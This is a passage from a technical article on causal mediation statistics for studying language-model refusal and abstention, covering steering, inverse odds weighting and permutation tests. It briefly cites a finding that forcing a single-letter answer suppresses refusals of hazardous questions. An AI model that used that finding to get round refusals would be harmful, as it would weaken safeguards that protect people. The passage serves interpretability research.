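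Another approach uses the logistic model to derive the direct and indirect effects as odds ratios, with an approximation that holds when the outcome is rare, meaning a rate of at most 10% in every combination of treatment and mediator. Rijnhart and colleagues applied such formulas to a trial of an education programme against smoking, with the intention to smoke as the mediator. The counts for the 864 adolescents give a total odds ratio of 0.603 for smoking, but the mediation formulas gave 0.529. In both groups, more than half of the adolescents who intended to smoke did so, so the outcome was far from rare among them. On the probability scale, the published counts show that the programme reduced smoking by 7.6 percentage points, 2.8 of them through intention if nothing confounds intention and smoking.

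*An empirical evaluation of approximate and exact regression-based causal mediation approaches* (Caubet, L'Espérance and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which the approximate formulas became less accurate once the outcome was common in even one such group. Exact formulas require a model of how the mediator varies, which is hard to specify for hundreds of correlated activations. Inverse odds weighting needs only a model of the treatment given the mediators.

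The indirect effect's share of the total depends on the scale, even when the method is exact. The three refusal rates in the running example are 4%, 10% and 36%. As odds ratios, the direct effect is 2.67 and the indirect effect is 5.06, which multiply to a total effect of 13.5. The indirect effect is 62% of the total on the log odds scale but 81% on the probability scale. Any claim that some activations carry "most of the effect" should therefore specify the scale. The probability scale is the one that measures changes in how often the model refuses.

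### Steering a model towards or away from abstaining

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues applied the logistic product formula to a language model's decision to abstain. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. In the prompt, they warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

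The treatment was activation steering, adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. To find the vector, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token over 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its chosen answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions on which that preference was weak. They then steered the model in both directions, at four strengths each, on 500 other questions. The abstention rate, averaged over layers 30 to 40, was 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

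The mediation analysis asked whether steering changed the model's confidence or changed how the model turned confidence into a decision. Let $C_1,\dots,C_4$ be the model's probabilities for the four answers and $C_5$ its probability for abstaining, all after a rescaling that makes confidence match accuracy. The first mediator is the shift in confidence from abstaining to answering, relative to the same question without steering:

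$$M_1=D-D^{\text{baseline}},\qquad D=\max(C_1,\dots,C_4)-C_5.$$

For the second mediator, the researchers fitted two logistic curves that predict abstention from the highest answer probability $C_m$, one for runs without steering ($b$) and one for steered runs ($s$). The "policy shift" is the gap between the curves at the confidence of the trial:

$$M_2=\sigma(\alpha_s+\beta_s C_m)-\sigma(\alpha_b+\beta_b C_m),$$

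where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log odds back into a probability. With $X$ for the signed strength of the steering, linear regressions gave its effects $a_1$ and $a_2$ on the mediators, and two logistic models gave the rest:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y=1)=c'X+b_1M_1+b_2M_2,\qquad \operatorname{logit}P(Y=1)=cX.$$

Each question appears in the data once for every steering strength, so the observations for a question are not independent. The researchers used a cluster bootstrap to account for this. They drew questions at random with replacement, kept all the observations for each one, and re-estimated the paths, repeating this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the estimates form the confidence interval.

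| Mediator | Effect of steering on it | Its effect on the log odds of abstaining | Product (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 (−0.65 to −0.47) |
| Policy shift | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 (−0.24 to −0.19) |

The direct effect $c'$ was −0.32 and the total effect $c$ was −0.82 (−0.89 to −0.67). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the confidence shift accounts for 67.1% of the total effect and the policy shift for 26.2%.

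The three parts, −0.55, −0.22 and −0.32, add up to −1.09, a third more than the total of −0.82. The paper acknowledges this mismatch, attributes it to the logit, and maintains that the relative contributions can still be interpreted. But the parts come from a model that includes the mediators and the total from one that does not. Non-collapsibility puts the two models' coefficients on different scales, so a percentage that divides a part by the total has no clear meaning. If we divide each part by the sum of the parts instead, the confidence shift accounts for about half, the policy shift for a fifth, and the direct effect for the rest. The confidence shift is still the largest contributor, but its share is smaller than the published figure.

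The researchers also repeated the analysis with question difficulty as a covariate and the confidence shift as the only mediator. The indirect effect was −0.60, the direct effect −0.30 and the total −0.84, so the mismatch between the total and the sum of the direct and indirect effects was much smaller. The direct effect was about the same as with two mediators. In a linear model, adding a second mediator that carries a separate part of the effect would reduce the direct effect by that amount. Here, adding the policy shift mostly added to the sum instead.

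### A mediator computed from the outcome

Both mediators contain the outcome, which is a more serious problem than the arithmetic. Gemma used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token, so it abstained exactly when $C_5$ was larger than every other option, meaning $D$ was negative. If $D$ were the mediator, the whole effect of steering would have to pass through it, just as the whole effect of a prompt passes through a complete layer. $M_1$ is $D$ minus a constant for each question. A steering vector that only made the token for "abstain" more likely would also lower $D$, and the analysis would record a shift in confidence.

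The policy shift is circular in another way, because the curves that define it are fitted to the same abstentions that the final model uses it to predict. The shift is also not an activation or any other state of the network, so nobody could patch it to check the estimate.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this objection. The researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. When they measured confidence beforehand, on the same questions without an abstention option, abstention correlated with both confidence (−0.69) and the threshold (0.63). When they took confidence from the probabilities in the abstention task itself, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11. They concluded that this second measure, which they called "post-decisional", already reflected the decision. The confidence shift in the steering experiment comes from the same kind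 of probabilities.

Kumaran and colleagues state two assumptions for their mediation analysis: that nothing unmeasured confounds steering and abstention, and that steering changes confidence, which then changes abstention. The first holds because the experimenters set the steering themselves. The second is doubtful when confidence and abstention are two readings of the same set of probabilities. They also argue that comparing each question with itself removes stable differences between questions, and that the two mediators are correlated weakly enough (−0.24) to treat as parallel paths. The analysis also requires that the mediators and abstention have no unmeasured common causes. The researchers addressed one such cause, question difficulty, in the repeated analysis.

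None of this affects the main experimental result, that steering along this direction changed the abstention rate by almost 60 points. But it means the mediation analysis adds little evidence about how the steering worked. A subset of the activations in a layer between the steering and the output would have been a better mediator, because its share of the effect is not fixed in advance.

In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) separated confidence from the decision. He first had models answer a question and rate their confidence, without mentioning abstention. He then showed them their answer and let them commit to it or withdraw it. The models' verbal confidence usually predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Confidence computed from token probabilities showed no such consistent gap. "Confidence"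 therefore refers to at least two different variables, and a mediation study has to specify which one it uses.

### One token or a whole response

When the behaviour is a single token, such as the number of the abstention option, the outcome can be that token's exact softmax probability instead of a sampled 0 or 1. This removes the sampling noise without changing the average.

The alternative is the logit difference, the model's score for one token minus its score for another. It reflects what each component adds to the residual stream more directly than probability does. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logits can also reveal components that make an answer less likely. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that these components' effects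 may not be visible in probabilities that are already close to zero. The choice of measure affects what researchers find. In patching experiments on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

Averaging the logits of individual prompts also avoids non-collapsibility. If every prompt in the constructed table has its cell's refusal probability, the average logit rises from −1.10 to 1.10 when the word is added, a change of 2.20 whether or not we take the activation into account. But average logits can change a great deal while behaviour hardly changes. A rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand changes the logit about as much as a rise from 3% to 97%. Logit differences are therefore more useful for exploring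 which components matter, and probabilities for measuring how much of the behaviour they account for.

A refusal is usually a whole response, and its first token is an imperfect substitute. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, put questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to two models. Llama-3.1-8B began 99.5% of its refusals with "I", but only 1.7% of its other responses. Qwen3-8B began 94.4% of its refusals with "I" or "As", and 0.8% of its other responses. However, Qwen refused only 375 times in more than 29,000 responses, so by these figures about 40% of its responses that began with "I" or "As" were not refusals. The share was 13% for Llama, which refused more often. The first token also matches refusals partly because the researchers identified them by searching for phrases such as "I cannot".

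Turning the task into multiple choice does not solve the problem, because it can change the behaviour under study. Epifantsev and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that Llama usually refused in their open-ended form and added an instruction to reply with a single letter. The probability of the refusal token fell from about 0.5 to about 0.05. The first token can be unreliable even for multiple-choice answers. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Llama2-7b-Chat's written answer differed from the option with the highest first-token probability in 51.4% of cases.

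For long responses it is safer to label the whole text, usually with a second language model as the judge. Judges make mistakes, but these do limited damage if they are unrelated to the treatment and the activations. If the judge recognises a share $s$ of true refusals and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other responses, a true refusal rate $p$ appears as

$$f+(s-f)\,p.$$

The total, direct and indirect effects on the probability scale shrink by the same factor, $s-f$, so the indirect share stays the same. Odds ratios do not have this property. The argument fails if the judge reads the prompt and reacts to the alarming word itself, so the researcher should give the judge either the request with that word removed or only the response.

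### Repeated answers and related prompts

A model that samples its answers may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Drawing several answers per prompt gives a better estimate of that prompt's refusal rate, but it does not give more prompts. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of an average over $N$ prompts with $R$ answers each as

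$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the true rates between prompts and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. More answers reduce only the second term. The researchers ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, and estimated that for the median model even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. They sampled at a low temperature, a setting that makes answers less varied. Repetition would help more with requests that a model refuses about half the time.

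Repetition is still less valuable when the mediators are activations at the last prompt token, because ten answers to a prompt provide ten outcomes but only one value of $M$. The simplest approach is to keep one row per prompt and use the share of refusals as the outcome. Treating the answers as independent cases makes the results look too certain. If $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the interval is too narrow by a factor of

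$$\sqrt{1+(R-1)\rho}.$$

In the programming study, $\rho$ was typically about 0.74, and with five runs per problem, the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs in a pilot study to estimate the two variances, then using the rest of the budget for new problems.

Related prompts should also be grouped into clusters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster, because they share a topic and a level of difficulty. In a matched design, the versions of a request with and without the alarming word also belong in one cluster. The bootstrap should draw whole clusters, as it did in the steering study. Standard errors that allow for clustering are unreliable when there are few clusters. A thousand prompts written from 20 templates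 may amount to only 20 clusters, and *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 as the usual minimum.

### Rare behaviours

Some of the behaviours that matter most for safety occur in fewer than one response in a thousand. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 tests without a harmful response are enough to rule out a rate of 1% at the usual 5% error level. But 520 tests without a harmful response barely distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. That result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way.

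Mediation analysis needs even more data, because it depends on the behaviour occurring at particular activation values. In the running example, eight refusals with a low activation accounted for 34 of the 100 weighted refusals. If refusals were a hundred times rarer, a study of the same size would almost certainly contain no low-activation refusals. The estimate of $E[Y(1,M(0))]$ would then be about a third too low on average, and the indirect effect would look larger than it is.

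One remedy is to borrow the design of case-control studies, in which epidemiologists recruit patients with a rare disease and a similar number of people without it. A researcher could generate 100,000 responses, find 500 with the behaviour (the cases), and analyse them together with 500 of the others (the controls). Selecting responses by their outcome distorts the distribution of the activations. Caubet and colleagues describe a correction that gives each case the weight $\pi/p$ and each control $(1-\pi)/(1-p)$, where $\pi$ is the rate of the outcome in the population and $p$ its rate in the sample. Here the weights are 0.01 and 1.99. Epidemiologists often have to take $\pi$ from another source, but an experimenter who generated all the responses knows it. The researcher still has to generate and label all 100,000 responses, but doesn't have to record and analyse activations for the 99,000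 that weren't selected.

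## Testing a set of activations together with inverse odds weighting

### Predicting the treatment from the mediators

To avoid having to model the mediators, Tchetgen Tchetgen proposed inverse odds weighting in a 2012 working paper, *Inverse Odds Ratio-Weighted Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis*, which became a journal article in 2013. Tchetgen Tchetgen later co-wrote the practical guide in which Nguyen and colleagues analysed the housing experiment. According to the guide, a conventional model of just ten normally distributed mediators requires ten regressions and 45 correlations. A residual stream with 4,096 coordinates would require more than eight million correlations.

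The alternative is to turn the regression around and predict the treatment from the mediators. A single logistic regression is then enough, because an odds ratio is the same in both directions. In a new constructed example, 1,000 requests appear with and without the alarming word. An activation is either on or off, and it raises the refusal rate whether or not the word is present:

| Activation | Prompts with the word | Refusals among them | Prompts without the word | Refusals among them | Weight of treated prompts |
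|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 80 (10%) | 4 |
| On | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 0.25 |

The odds that the activation is on are 4 to 1 with the word and 1 to 4 without it, so the odds ratio is 16. In the other direction, the odds that a prompt contains the word are 4 to 1 when the activation is on and 1 to 4 when it is off, so the odds ratio is again 16.

Tchetgen Tchetgen's original method weights each treated case by the inverse of this odds ratio, measured from a reference value of the mediators. With "off" as the reference, the weights are 1 for off and 1/16 for on. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a more stable version that uses the inverse odds, which gives the weights in the table. In both versions, a prompt with the activation on counts for a sixteenth as much as one with it off, so the weighted refusal rate is the same:

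$$\frac{40\times 4+480\times 0.25}{1000}=0.28.$$

The unweighted refusal rates are 18% without the word and 52% with it, so the total effect is 34 percentage points. The direct effect is 28 − 18 = 10 points, and the indirect effect is 52 − 28 = 24 points. The two versions can differ slightly when the outcome model includes covariates. In the housing data, the estimates were almost identical, and the inverse odds gave smaller standard errors.

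The outcome model doesn't include the mediators, so the researcher doesn't have to specify how the treatment and the mediators interact. However, the model of the treatment must be right, and the estimates are often imprecise. In the housing experiment, which had 3,401 adults, the four neighbourhood factors accounted for 49% of the vouchers' effect on obesity. But the risk ratio for the indirect effect was 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.02, which includes 1 (no effect). With the economic factor as the only mediator, the estimate was almost the same (0.96) and the interval was narrower, from 0.92 to 1.00.

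Andrews, Shpitser and colleagues (2020) had similar difficulty in *Examining the causal mediating role of brain pathology*, a study of 2,872 older adults. They estimated that two signs of damage to the brain's blood supply carried 34% of the effect of diabetes on cognitive impairment, with a 90% interval from −32% to 98%. Since the estimate was this uncertain with two mediators, hundreds of mediators need to be compressed in some way before the analysis.

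### The microbiome test

HT-MMIOW, the test that Moroishi and colleagues applied to infants' gut bacteria, compresses the mediators and then tests their joint indirect effect. It has seven steps:

1. Replace every zero count with 0.5 and convert the abundances to log-ratios. Each new coordinate compares two groups of taxa, $R$ and $S$, with $r$ and $s$ members. Its value is $\sqrt{rs/(r+s)}\,\log\big(g(m_R)/g(m_S)\big)$, where $g$ is the geometric mean. The $p$ abundances, which sum to one, become $p-1$ numbers without that constraint.
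2. Reduce these numbers to a few components $U$ with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). UMAP draws a map of the samples, usually in two dimensions, that places samples with similar bacteria close together. The map coordinates replace the taxa as mediators.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the treatment from $U$ and any covariates $X$.
4. Calculate the inverse odds weights from its predictions.
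5. Regress the outcome on the treatment and covariates twice, first without the weights and then with them. The treatment's coefficient is $\beta_1$ (the total effect) in the first regression and $\gamma_1$ (the direct effect) in the second.
6. Calculate the test statistic $T=\beta_1-\gamma_1$, which estimates the indirect effect.
7. Shuffle the data many times and recalculate $T$ each time. The P-value is the share of shuffles in which $T$ is further from zero than in the real data.

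Without covariates, the refusal rate of the untreated prompts appears in both coefficients and cancels. If $h$ is the scale of the regression, $r_1$ the refusal rate of the treated prompts and $r_1^w$ their weighted rate, then

$$T=h(r_1)-h(r_1^w).$$

The untreated prompts therefore affect $T$ only through the weights. In the constructed example, logistic regression gives

$$T=\ln\frac{0.52}{0.48}-\ln\frac{0.28}{0.72}\approx 1.02.$$

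Non-collapsibility does not distort this difference, because both terms are rates over all the treated prompts.

Moroishi and colleagues' R package chooses $h$ automatically, although they describe it as the user's choice. For an outcome with two values, the function in *R/Compute_Mult_Test_Stat_adj.R* fits a quasi-Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the probability. The statistic is then $\ln(0.52/0.28)\approx 0.62$, meaning that the refusal rate with the word is $e^{0.62}\approx 1.86$ times what it would be with the activation at its untreated values. To compare this result with patching, a researcher can convert it to the difference of 24 percentage points.

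### Changes for activations

The package's main function always performs the log-ratio step, which activations do not need and which is undefined for negative activations. The function would also change every inactive SAE latent to 0.5. The lower-level function that calculates $T$ accepts any matrix of mediators, so a researcher can prepare the activations separately and pass them to it.

UMAP normally uses the straight-line distances between samples. Rotating the axes of the residual stream doesn't change these distances, so the test doesn't depend on the choice of axes, unlike tests of single coordinates. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance would make the test depend on the axes again, but without rescaling, a few coordinates with very large values could dominate the distances.

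A more serious problem is that UMAP doesn't use the treatment or the outcome. With 1,000 different requests, most of the variation in the activations probably comes from the requests' topics. A two-dimensional map might separate cooking requests from programming requests but lose the effect of a single added word. The test counts as direct any part of the effect that the components don't capture, so a poor reduction can hide a large indirect effect.

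UMAP components are also hard to check by patching, because their values depend on the whole set of samples and no simple operation on the model sets one of them to a chosen value. A few linear directions in the activation space would suit a language model better, and patching could change exactly the directions that the test used. One could be the average difference between activations with and without the word, and another could be a direction that predicts refusal. The researcher should estimate them from separate prompts, since directions fitted to the test data would also fit its noise. If a direction separates prompts with and without the word too well, the weights become extreme.

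The treatment model may also need nonlinear terms. Suppose the word moves prompts from both ends of a direction towards its middle. A logistic regression with only a linear term would miss this relationship, so all the treated prompts would get nearly the same weight and $T$ would be close to zero, even if the direction carried the whole effect. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding polynomial terms, such as the square of a mediator, in such cases.

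### Simulations and the birth cohort

Moroishi and colleagues simulated studies with 50, 70, 100, 150, 300 and 500 people, and with either as many taxa as people or twice as many. The exposure affected half of the taxa, and 1, 5 or 10 of those influenced the outcome. They compared UMAP with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the variables with uncorrelated combinations, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. They tried PCA keeping all of the variance, PCA keeping 80% of it, and PCA followed by UMAP.

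For yes-or-no outcomes, UMAP alone had about as much power as PCA followed by UMAP, and PCA alone did worse. For continuous outcomes, where PCA alone also did poorly, keeping 80% of the variance was generally better than keeping all of it. Moroishi and colleagues suggest that fewer components give the test more power. When there are at least as many taxa as people, keeping all the variance leaves almost as many components as people. A logistic regression can then separate the treated from the untreated perfectly, which makes the weights useless.

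These results are weak evidence for preferring UMAP with activations. They come from simulated bacterial communities, and PCA did worse partly because it kept too many components. The comparison also did not include a small set of directions chosen with the treatment and outcome in mind.

The researchers also compared HT-MMIOW with the test introduced in *A distance-based approach for testing the mediation effect of the human microbiome* (Zhang, Wei and Chen, 2018). HT-MMIOW had more power in every condition, but the comparison is uneven for yes-or-no outcomes because the other test was designed for continuous ones. Power increased with the sample size, the number of true mediators and the strength of their effects. Detecting small indirect effects required many true mediators, which is a drawback if only a few attention heads carry a word's effect.

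For yes-or-no outcomes, HT-MMIOW produced too many false positives at the usual 0.05 threshold, so some of its apparent power there may be spurious. At a threshold of 0.01, false positives almost disappeared and the test still had more power than its competitor. A study of refusal should at least use the stricter threshold. Other researchers have given the test little attention so far, and it is not among the 13 methods Jiang and Li compare in their 2026 review.

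In the birth cohort, the P-value of 0.008 meets the stricter threshold, but it is based on little data. Of the 412 children, 72 had mothers who took antibiotics during pregnancy, and 39 developed an allergy by the age of five. At the overall rate, only about seven of the 72 exposed children would have had an allergy. The statistic depends mainly on how the weights redistribute those few cases. Moroishi and colleagues do not report the size or direction of the indirect effect.

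The adjustment for age is also questionable. Some families had been in the study longer than others, so the researchers adjusted for the child's age at diagnosis or, for children without an allergy, at the last follow-up. The outcome partly determines this age, so adjusting for it can distort the estimated effect. The equivalent mistake with a language model would be to adjust for response length when studying refusal, since refusals tend to be short.

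### What the permutation test shuffles

Moroishi and colleagues do not explain in the article which data they shuffle, but their code shows it. The main function in *R/HTMMIOW.R* (2022) shuffles the rows of the UMAP components and leaves the treatment, outcome and covariates in place, so each person receives someone else's components. This breaks the mediators' links with both the treatment and the outcome.

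The indirect effect can be zero when only one of these links is missing, for example when an activation responds to the alarming word but doesn't influence refusal, or influences refusal but doesn't respond to the word. The shuffle shows how $T$ would vary if the components were related to neither the word nor refusal, so it doesn't reproduce either of these cases.

After a shuffle, the components carry no information about the treatment, so the logistic regression predicts nearly the same probability for every prompt and the treated prompts all get nearly the same weight. The weighted refusal rate is then almost equal to the unweighted one, and $T$ is close to zero. In the real data, a strong link between the word and the activation makes the weights very unequal. In the constructed example, with weights of 4 and 0.25, the weighted rate from 1,000 prompts is only about as precise as an unweighted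 rate from 308. $T$ can then be far from zero by chance, and the shuffles do not reproduce this variation.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate for a single on-off activation, because the product formula is then exact on the probability scale:

$$T=(\hat p_1-\hat p_0)(\hat r_{\text{on}}-\hat r_{\text{off}}).$$

Here $\hat p_1$ is the share of prompts with the word that have the activation on, and $\hat p_0$ is the same share for prompts without the word. $\hat r_{\text{on}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{off}}$ are the refusal rates of treated prompts with the activation on and off. In a changed version of the constructed example, the activation has no influence on refusal, and 52% of treated prompts get a refusal whether it is on or off.

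- In the real data, the first factor is still 0.6. The second varies around zero with a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points, so $T$ has a standard deviation of 2.4 points.
- In the shuffled data, both factors vary around zero, with standard deviations of about 2.2 and 3.2 points. Their product has a standard deviation of only 0.07 points.

With the shuffles, any $T$ beyond about 0.15 points would be significant at the 5% level, so roughly 95% of such studies would report an indirect effect that does not exist. The opposite case, where the activation raises refusals by 40 points but does not respond to the word, is nearly as bad. An activation that encodes the topic is one example. If a coin toss decides which requests get the word, $T$ has a standard deviation of 0.9 points in this case.

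This is far worse than the inflation Moroishi and colleagues describe. They do not specify which links were missing from their simulations of the null hypothesis. If both were missing, or if two UMAP components retained little of the exposure's effect, the shuffle would have been close to valid. It may be less valid for the birth cohort, since they cite earlier evidence that antibiotics during pregnancy change the infant gut. If the components captured that change, the true P-value could be well above 0.008.

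A better permutation test for this purpose keeps the activations and weights fixed and shuffles the outcomes among the treated prompts. This removes only the link between activation and refusal, and in the example it gives $T$ the correct standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the analysis adjusts for topic, the test should shuffle outcomes within topics. The researcher also needs evidence that the word changes the activations. With matched pairs, a second test could check this by randomly swapping the labels "with" and "without" within each pair. A claim of mediation would require both tests to be significant. Activations downstream of the word nearly always respond to it, so the claim would usually depend on the outcome test.

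The bootstrap, which Nguyen and colleagues used for the housing data, is another option. It preserves both links and gives a confidence interval for the indirect effect, which is more informative than a P-value.

The package also calculates very small P-values incorrectly. In the example Moroishi and colleagues provide with it, none of the 5,000 shuffled statistics exceeds the observed one, and the function returns a P-value of exactly 0. Counting the observed data as one more arrangement gives 1/5,001, or about 0.0002, which is the smallest P-value that 5,000 random shuffles can support.

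### Tests based on distances

Other global tests summarise the mediators as a table of distances between every pair of samples. Microbiome researchers use measures such as Bray–Curtis, which compares the abundances in two samples, and Jaccard, which compares the lists of taxa present. For activations, the straight-line distance would be a natural choice. The best-known tests of this type are Zhang, Wei and Chen's MedTest and two successors, MODIMA and PERMANOVA-med. Hamidi, Wallace and Alekseyenko (2019) introduced MODIMA in *MODIMA, a Method for Multivariate Omnibus Distance Mediation Analysis*, and Yue and Hu (2022) introduced PERMANOVA-med in *Extension of PERMANOVA to Testing the Mediation Effect of the Microbiome*.

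| Test | Statistic | What it shuffles | Adjusts for covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HT-MMIOW | Total minus direct coefficient | The mediator components, which breaks both links | Yes |
| MedTest | For each principal component of the distances, its correlation with the treatment times its correlation with the outcome, added up | Treatment, outcome, or both, keeping the largest result | Yes |
| MODIMA | Distance correlation of treatment and mediators, times that of mediators and outcome given the treatment | Only the variable with the weaker link | No |
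| PERMANOVA-med | Variation in the distances that the treatment explains, times that which the outcome explains given the treatment (as F statistics) | Treatment, outcome, or both, keeping the largest result | Yes |

The three distance-based tests all allow for the possibility that only one link is missing. For each shuffle, PERMANOVA-med calculates the product with the treatment link broken, with the outcome link broken and with both broken, then compares the observed statistic with the largest of the three. Yue and Hu simulated 856 taxa in 100 or 200 samples and found false positive rates between 0.4% and 5.2% for this test at the 5% level. MODIMA's rate reached 12.6% when the exposure had a strong direct effect, and 38.5% when there was a confounder, which MODIMA cannot adjust for. These simulations all used continuous outcomes, so the rates may differ for a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal.

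MedTest controlled false positives, but its results depended heavily on its principal components. In a study of dietary fibre and body mass index in 98 people, its combined P-value over five distance measures was 0.011, but rose to 0.335 after Yue and Hu removed bacteria that appeared in fewer than five people. The P-value of PERMANOVA-med hardly changed, from 0.086 to 0.093. SAE latents pose the same risk, because many are active on only a few prompts.

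The distance-based tests also differ from inverse odds weighting in what they detect. PERMANOVA-med can be significant when the treatment affects one part of the mediators and a different part affects the outcome. Yue and Hu accept this because they regard a microbial community as a connected whole, but it would be misleading in a language model. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the alarming word moved only the first and the refusal score depended only on the second. With enough data, PERMANOVA-med would indicate mediation, although restoring both coordinates to their untreated values would not change the refusal score. A large set of activations almost always contains something that responds to the word and something that predicts refusal, so the test would be significant for most such sets.

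Inverse odds weighting handles this example correctly if the treatment model is right. The weights restore the untreated distribution of the first coordinate, and the second coordinate has the same distribution with and without the word. The weighted refusal rate therefore equals the unweighted one, apart from sampling error, and $T$ is close to zero. For language models, this is the strongest reason to prefer inverse odds weighting, with a different permutation scheme, to a distance-based test.

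### How precisely a significant result locates the effect

Suppose a researcher tests the outputs of all the attention heads in one layer at the last prompt token and gets a significant result. If the assumptions hold, the alarming word affects refusal partly through those outputs. The result does not show which heads are responsible, and Moroishi and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent limitation for microbes. An earlier or later layer may also carry the same effect.

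A non-significant result does not rule out the set as a mediator either. The reduction may have discarded the relevant direction, the sample may have been too small, or two heads with opposite effects may have cancelled each other out.

Comparing nested sets of mediators gives some further information. Zugna, Popovic and colleagues (2022), in *Applied causal inference methods for sequential mediators*, studied 4,797 Italian infants to learn how a mother's depression or anxiety in pregnancy affects wheezing. Using inverse odds weighting, they estimated a 3% increase in wheezing through birth complications, and a 5% increase through birth complications and early respiratory infections together. Both intervals were wide and included zero. Inverse odds weighting could not divide the 5% between the two mediators, one of which may influence the other. Using a different method that needed more modelling,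 the researchers estimated that all of it went through the infections.

Sets of activations from successive layers raise the same difficulty. Within one layer, the heads at a given position do not influence one another, so a researcher can test each separately and interpret its result more easily. But testing 32 heads at the 5% level would produce one or two false positives on average, even if none of the heads carried any of the effect.

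## When the activations reveal which input was given

Inverse odds weighting relies on treated prompts whose activations look like those of untreated prompts. If there are only a few such prompts, the estimate depends on those few, and if there are none, no estimate is possible from the data. This problem also occurs in medical research, but it is especially common in language models because the activations that follow a word usually encode it.

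### The overlap assumption

Statisticians call the requirement that such cases exist overlap, or positivity. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, set out its exact form for several kinds of mediation effect. Let $X$ stand for measured features of the request, such as its topic. Estimating $E[Y(1,M(0))]$ requires

$$P(M=m\mid A=1,X=x)>\beta\ge 0$$

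for every $x$ that occurs and every $m$ with $P(M=m\mid A=0,X=x)>0$. In words, any activation value that occurs without the alarming word must also occur with it, among requests with the same features. With $\beta=0$, the value only has to be possible. A positive $\beta$ sets a minimum frequency, which matters in a finite sample. For continuous activations, densities replace the probabilities.

The overlap condition applies in one direction only. Suppose an SAE latent is always zero without the word and active on 600 of 1,000 prompts with it. The 400 treated prompts on which it stays at zero can stand in for the untreated ones. The other 600 get a weight of zero, so it doesn't matter that their activations never occur without the word. For the reverse effect, which gives untreated runs their treated activations, the same latent violates overlap because it is never active on an untreated prompt.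 Chatton and colleagues suggest checking both directions and preferring the one with fewer violations, but in a language model the two directions measure different effects.

Some violations are structural, meaning that a value cannot occur in a group, while others are random gaps in the sample. More data can fix only the random ones. Chatton and colleagues simulated a study in which one mediator value never occurred among the treated members of one subgroup. The estimate of $E[Y(1,M(0))]$ was 3.1% too low with both 1,000 and 10,000 cases.

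### How much the activations reveal

The violation is structural for a model's complete state at the last token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under mild conditions on a transformer's design and training, different prompts produce different final states at the last token with probability one. They found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons across six models. A prompt with the alarming word always differs from one with a neutral word, so no complete state can occur in both groups.

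The theorem does not cover small parts of a layer, and it would hold even if the activations differed only in the tenth decimal place. Probes show how easy the difference is to find. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used matched prompts much like those in the running example. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours option A, and varied which option the hint named. Models often switched their answers to the hinted option. In one test on Qwen-3-8B, a probe of the residual stream at the start of the model's reasoning identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Detecting whether a prompt contains a hint at all is probably no harder.

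Probes also separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.998 at the request's last token and 1.000 at the last token of the whole prompt in eight chat models. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an average of 0.982 in 12 smaller models, using only 100 examples of each kind.

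These figures partly reflect where the requests came from. In one collection, all the harmful requests ended with a full stop and most of the harmless ones did not, so Llorente-Saguer had to strip the punctuation. When Cao and colleagues tested their probes on requests from new sources, the AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96. Against harmless requests written to look harmful, it was between 0.67 and 0.93. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The running example uses requests of this kind. Values along a single harmfulness direction might therefore be similar for many prompts with and without the alarming word, even though the full state reveals whether the word is present.

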